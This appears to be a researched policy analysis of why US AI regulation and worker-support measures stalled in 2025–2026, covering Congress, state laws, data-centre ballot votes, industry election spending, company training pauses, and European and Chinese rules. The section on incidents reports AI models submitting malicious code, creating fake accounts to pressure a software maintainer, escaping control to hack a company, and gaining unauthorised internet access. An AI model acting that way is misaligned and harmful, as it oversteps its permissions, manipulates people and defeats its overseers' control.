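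The timing of an AI accident, like that of a pandemic, can't be predicted, and officials may already know about weaknesses that voters have never heard of. The British experience suggests that officials should rehearse for more than one kind of emergency and publish the results, since secrecy made it easier to leave the recommendations unfinished. A plan for a cyberattack would help little if the first trouble AI caused was large job losses among office workers.

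Warnings about AI and jobs most resemble those of the 1960s, which also came with proposals for a guaranteed income. The sceptics were right then, which is a good reason to ask whether weak demand or high interest rates explain today's layoffs. But they may not be right again, because AI can do a lot of office work that the machines of 1964 couldn't. The commission's approach still makes sense given this uncertainty, since helping people who lose their jobs is useful even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall.

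If AI displaces workers in particular occupations or towns while everyone else gets cheaper services, the China shock will be the closest precedent. Trade Adjustment Assistance required evidence that imports had contributed to a layoff, and a similar rule would be harder to apply to AI. A furniture worker could point to imported chairs, but a clerk would find it much harder to prove that she lost her job because of AI rather than a reorganisation or a bad year. A programme that paid her whatever the cause would avoid that problem, but it would cost more, and Congress would have to approve it before the layoffs began.

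## What moved and what blocked AI policy in 2025 and 2026

American politicians spent 2025 and 2026 arguing over who should regulate AI, and by December 2026 the country still had no national law on testing the most powerful systems. The delay has at least five possible explanations: the public may be in denial or not paying attention, leaders and experts may disagree, AI companies may be blocking rules, the government may fear falling behind China, or there may be no agreed plan. These explanations imply different outcomes. If inattention were the main obstacle, policy should have moved wherever voters paid attention, and if company influence were the main obstacle, the companies should have won most of their policy fights.

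### Congress, the states and the president

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Morgan and Shepardson (2025), in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, report that Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, while 17 Republican governors urged Congress to drop the ban. The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

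The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. By then the Senate's version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. A day earlier Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, had accepted a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices. She then changed her mind, and senators had little reason to defend a provision that was about to lose. Still, the companies lost, and their opponents talked mostly about children and consumers rather than machines that could do most people's jobs.

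On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that gave him part of what the Senate had refused. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. Its main justification was that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that American companies can't win it under fifty sets of rules. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most state rules on data centres.

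An executive order can't repeal a state law. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) therefore overstates the order's effect in saying that it "neutered" the states, although more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved. Days after the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California had passed a similar law in September. The threat of lawsuits may have discouraged other states from passing their own laws, but this is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

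The president's statements on AI changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026)). He compared the fears to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026)), and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)).

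On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

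The September posts come close to what Cohen called literal denial, though many people who have studied the evidence also doubt that AI will destroy humanity. The later statements fit solution aversion better, since Trump accepted that AI has dangers but objected to the remedy. But a politician's public statements are poor evidence of what he believes, and there was an election between the September posts and the later statements.

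Some of his opponents wanted far more than regulation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

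Voters told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by about three to one. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill of that kind, which would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to government testing. But members of Congress didn't agree on whether the danger justified such testing.

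### Where voters got their way

Voters had much more effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026, and voters decided against data centres in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and Piqua banned all data centres, while Sunbury and Defiance banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

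Several of the Ohio bans won more than 70 percent of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Campaigners tend to force votes where they expect to win, so these towns may be unusually hostile to data centres. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of all Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

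Voters' main concerns about data centres were energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years.

Data centres had also become an issue in state politics. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which the effect of data centres on electricity bills was a major issue. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion.

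The effect of data centres on who won seats in Congress is less clear. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger with helping Democrats, who won control of both chambers. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected that they would gain seven Senate seats. CBS News exit polls found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

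A local ballot measure let those Republicans vote against a data centre without voting against their party. Voters have no similar way to demand safety testing or support for displaced workers, because they choose members of Congress on many issues at once and AI rarely decides their vote.

Public support for helping workers was at least as high. The New Republic published a 2026 survey of 2,511 working-class registered voters in which at least 80 percent wanted government support for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, while 60 percent wanted a pause on data centres. Working Families Power, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for such policies, and some of the wording was loaded, such as a statement contrasting AI that works for working people with AI that makes billionaires richer. Even so, if public demand alone decided policy, governments should have acted on retraining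 at least as fast as on data centres.

The difference lies mostly in what each policy requires. A town council can refuse a building permit in one evening. The town gives up some jobs and tax revenue, but it doesn't have to create or fund an agency. A retraining programme needs a legislature to agree on who qualifies and who pays, and then staff to run it.

Data centre bans also do little to prepare people for transformative AI. A ban in Granville doesn't provide for testing models or supporting laid-off clerks, and the company may build in another state. Enough bans might slow AI development and give governments more time. But that delay would be a by-product of arguments about water and electricity, and a developer might remove much of the opposition by paying for its own power plant.

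### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

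The AI industry was divided. Leading the Future, the biggest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money didn't go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

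The two networks' largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. So Leading the Future may have punished Bores, but the candidate who beat him was not an opponent of regulation.

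Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Some campaign finance experts thought the companies had realised how unpopular they were. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

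White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the candidates backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. But most of the two industries' money came from cryptocurrency firms. White (2026) later put the crypto industry's share at $170 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, including $64 million spent on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Much of it supported Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly, so these candidates' defeats can't show that voters were punishing AI money in particular.

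These results weaken the claim that AI companies can buy whatever policy they want. The companies lost 99–1 in the Senate and did poorly in close elections. But elections are the most public part of politics, where Culpepper's work on business power suggests companies should be weakest. They did better with the executive order, which needed no vote. Lobbyists can also shape a bill's definitions long after voters have stopped following it, and election spending is a poor measure of that influence.

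### Pauses that voters hadn't demanded

Some of the clearest restraints on AI development in 2026 came from the companies themselves. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the model's security and its methods for making AI behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

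OpenAI's pauses were shorter, and at least one followed a failure. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in safety tests (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

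These decisions show that some kinds of caution don't require public pressure. A company can change its training schedule without persuading a legislature, and its engineers may see a problem months before voters hear of it. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits, model theft and losing business customers.

A pause lengthens the lead time, *L*, but doesn't shorten the government's delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That would barely help a government that needs years to build an unemployment scheme. Anthropic can also end the pause at any time, and its competitors don't have to join.

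### Whether the incidents were focusing events

People who hoped an accident would alert the public to the dangers of AI could cite several from the summer and autumn of 2026. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In another test, OpenAI's agents had escaped control and hacked a company.

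Officials and companies reacted to such incidents. OpenAI strengthened its containment of models after the September failure. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things (CBS News 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The incidents may also have influenced Trump's decision to set up a task force, but he called AI risk a hoax after several of them had happened.

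There is little sign that the incidents changed public opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same in late September as in February. Different pollsters asked the question each time, but a large rise in alarm over the summer would probably still have been visible. The incidents had no victims most people could picture, and people needed to know something about software testing to see why the incidents mattered.

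Later events had more visible consequences, but their causes were less clear. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, and the security executive Ori Segal argued that the rest of the attack hadn't needed AI (The Jerusalem Post 2026, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). A series of technology failures in mid-November included the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack (Associated Press 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*), so a voter stuck at an airport could reasonably blame old equipment.

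The September poll came before these later events, so it is too early to rule out an effect from them. So far the incidents seem to have worked as focusing events for people who already dealt with AI professionally. The issue that did draw ordinary voters did so without an accident, because they could see the construction site or the electricity bill.

### Europe and China

Public alarm about AI doesn't by itself explain which governments have regulated it. Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries, but the United States has no binding law like the European Union's AI Act.

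The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It wanted common rules for a single market and drew on European product safety law. Since August 2025 the act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. That is much closer to requiring safety testing than anything Congress has passed. European lawmakers could impose these requirements partly because few of the companies affected were European.

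The EU has recently focused more on catching up in AI, and fear of falling behind can weaken rules there as well as in America. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI a year later, in Dublin, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of building seven large computing centres for about €30 billion (Xinhua 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*).

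China's government doesn't depend on voters, but it has regulated AI for years. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for security assessment, partly to control political information, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), but rivalry with the United States is an obvious motive too.

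Chinese regulation weakens the argument, made by some Americans, that any serious rule would let China win the AI race. It shows that a government can believe it is in a race and still impose burdens on its own companies. It doesn't prove that the safety tests American campaigners want would be a light burden, because the Chinese rules cover different things. The United States may also have some room to be careful. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

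### Preparing for job losses

No large government appears to have built a programme specifically for mass job losses from AI, but several countries have general programmes that would help. Singapore gives people aged 40 and over credits for retraining and pays many of them an allowance while they study full time. Since 2022 Sweden has let experienced workers study for up to 44 weeks while receiving up to 80 percent of their pay, subject to a cap. Denmark combines easy hiring and firing with up to two years of unemployment insurance.

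The EU also has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large layoffs. Since 2021 it has covered layoffs of at least 200 workers whatever the cause, so a laid-off clerk wouldn't have to prove that AI was to blame, as American furniture workers had to prove that imports were. Governments designed all of these programmes for ordinary layoffs that affect a few industries at a time. If a tenth of office workers lost their jobs in two years, the programmes might run out of money or places, and workers would need new occupations to train for.

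American preparation consists mostly of gathering information about AI's effects on jobs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to study those effects and plan for different scenarios. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who report mass layoffs whether automation contributed. These steps are useful because a government that can't measure job losses from AI will struggle to direct help to the right people, but they don't give workers who lose their jobs any financial support.

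More ambitious plans remain proposals. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged the EU to test whether its unemployment benefits, schools and tax revenue would cope if half of all knowledge work became automatable within three to five years. The paper doesn't claim that this will happen, and notes that EU unemployment had fallen to 5.8 percent in 2025. A leader can expect advanced AI very soon and still lead a government that hasn't prepared for it. The paper quotes von der Leyen saying that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it the following year.

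In the United States, Casar supports a tax on AI companies to pay for a jobs programme, according to The New Republic. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have published a plan that covers workers and data centres. These plans compete with proposals for retraining, wage insurance and a universal basic income, and with the view that ordinary economic growth will be enough. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that warning people about AI doesn't make them favour one of these over another.

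### How much each explanation accounts for

The table gives rough judgements of how much each explanation contributed to the delay in the United States. Nobody has measured these contributions, and the explanations overlap. For instance, if a politician opposes rules because a donor does, that opposition is both disagreement among leaders and industry influence.

| Explanation | Testing and limits on powerful AI | Support for displaced workers |
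|---|---|---|
| Public denial | Very little | Very little |
| Low public priority | Some | Much |
| Disagreement among leaders and experts | Much | Much |
| Industry influence | Much, mainly in Washington | Little |
| Competition with China | Some | Almost none |
| No agreed proposal | Some | Much |

Denial was the least important obstacle to AI policy, because most Americans already expect job losses and want more regulation. The low priority voters give the issue matters more. Voters influenced local governments on data centres, where they cared enough to attend meetings and had a specific decision to vote on, but few politicians would have lost their seats for neglecting unemployment insurance for workers who later lose their jobs to AI.

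Competition with China can't be the main obstacle, because support for laid-off workers has advanced even less than testing rules, and paying them doesn't slow AI development. The race argument also failed to persuade senators in July 2025. It carries more weight with the president, who has used it to justify opposing rules he seems to dislike for other reasons too. Industry influence doesn't explain the lack of worker support well either. Companies have clear reasons to fight testing rules and limits on development, but less reason to fight income support unless they have to pay for it, and Amodei has himself proposed a tax on AI companies.

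Disagreement among leaders explains much of both delays. Some of it is reasonable, because experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive and nobody wants to build an expensive programme for the wrong problem. But testing the most capable models would be useful under a wide range of forecasts, so uncertainty about dates is a weaker excuse for delaying testing than for delaying a universal basic income.

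Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will need to "plant new forests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). If Republican control was the main obstacle, testing and worker support bills should then at least reach a vote, though Trump can still veto them until January 2029.
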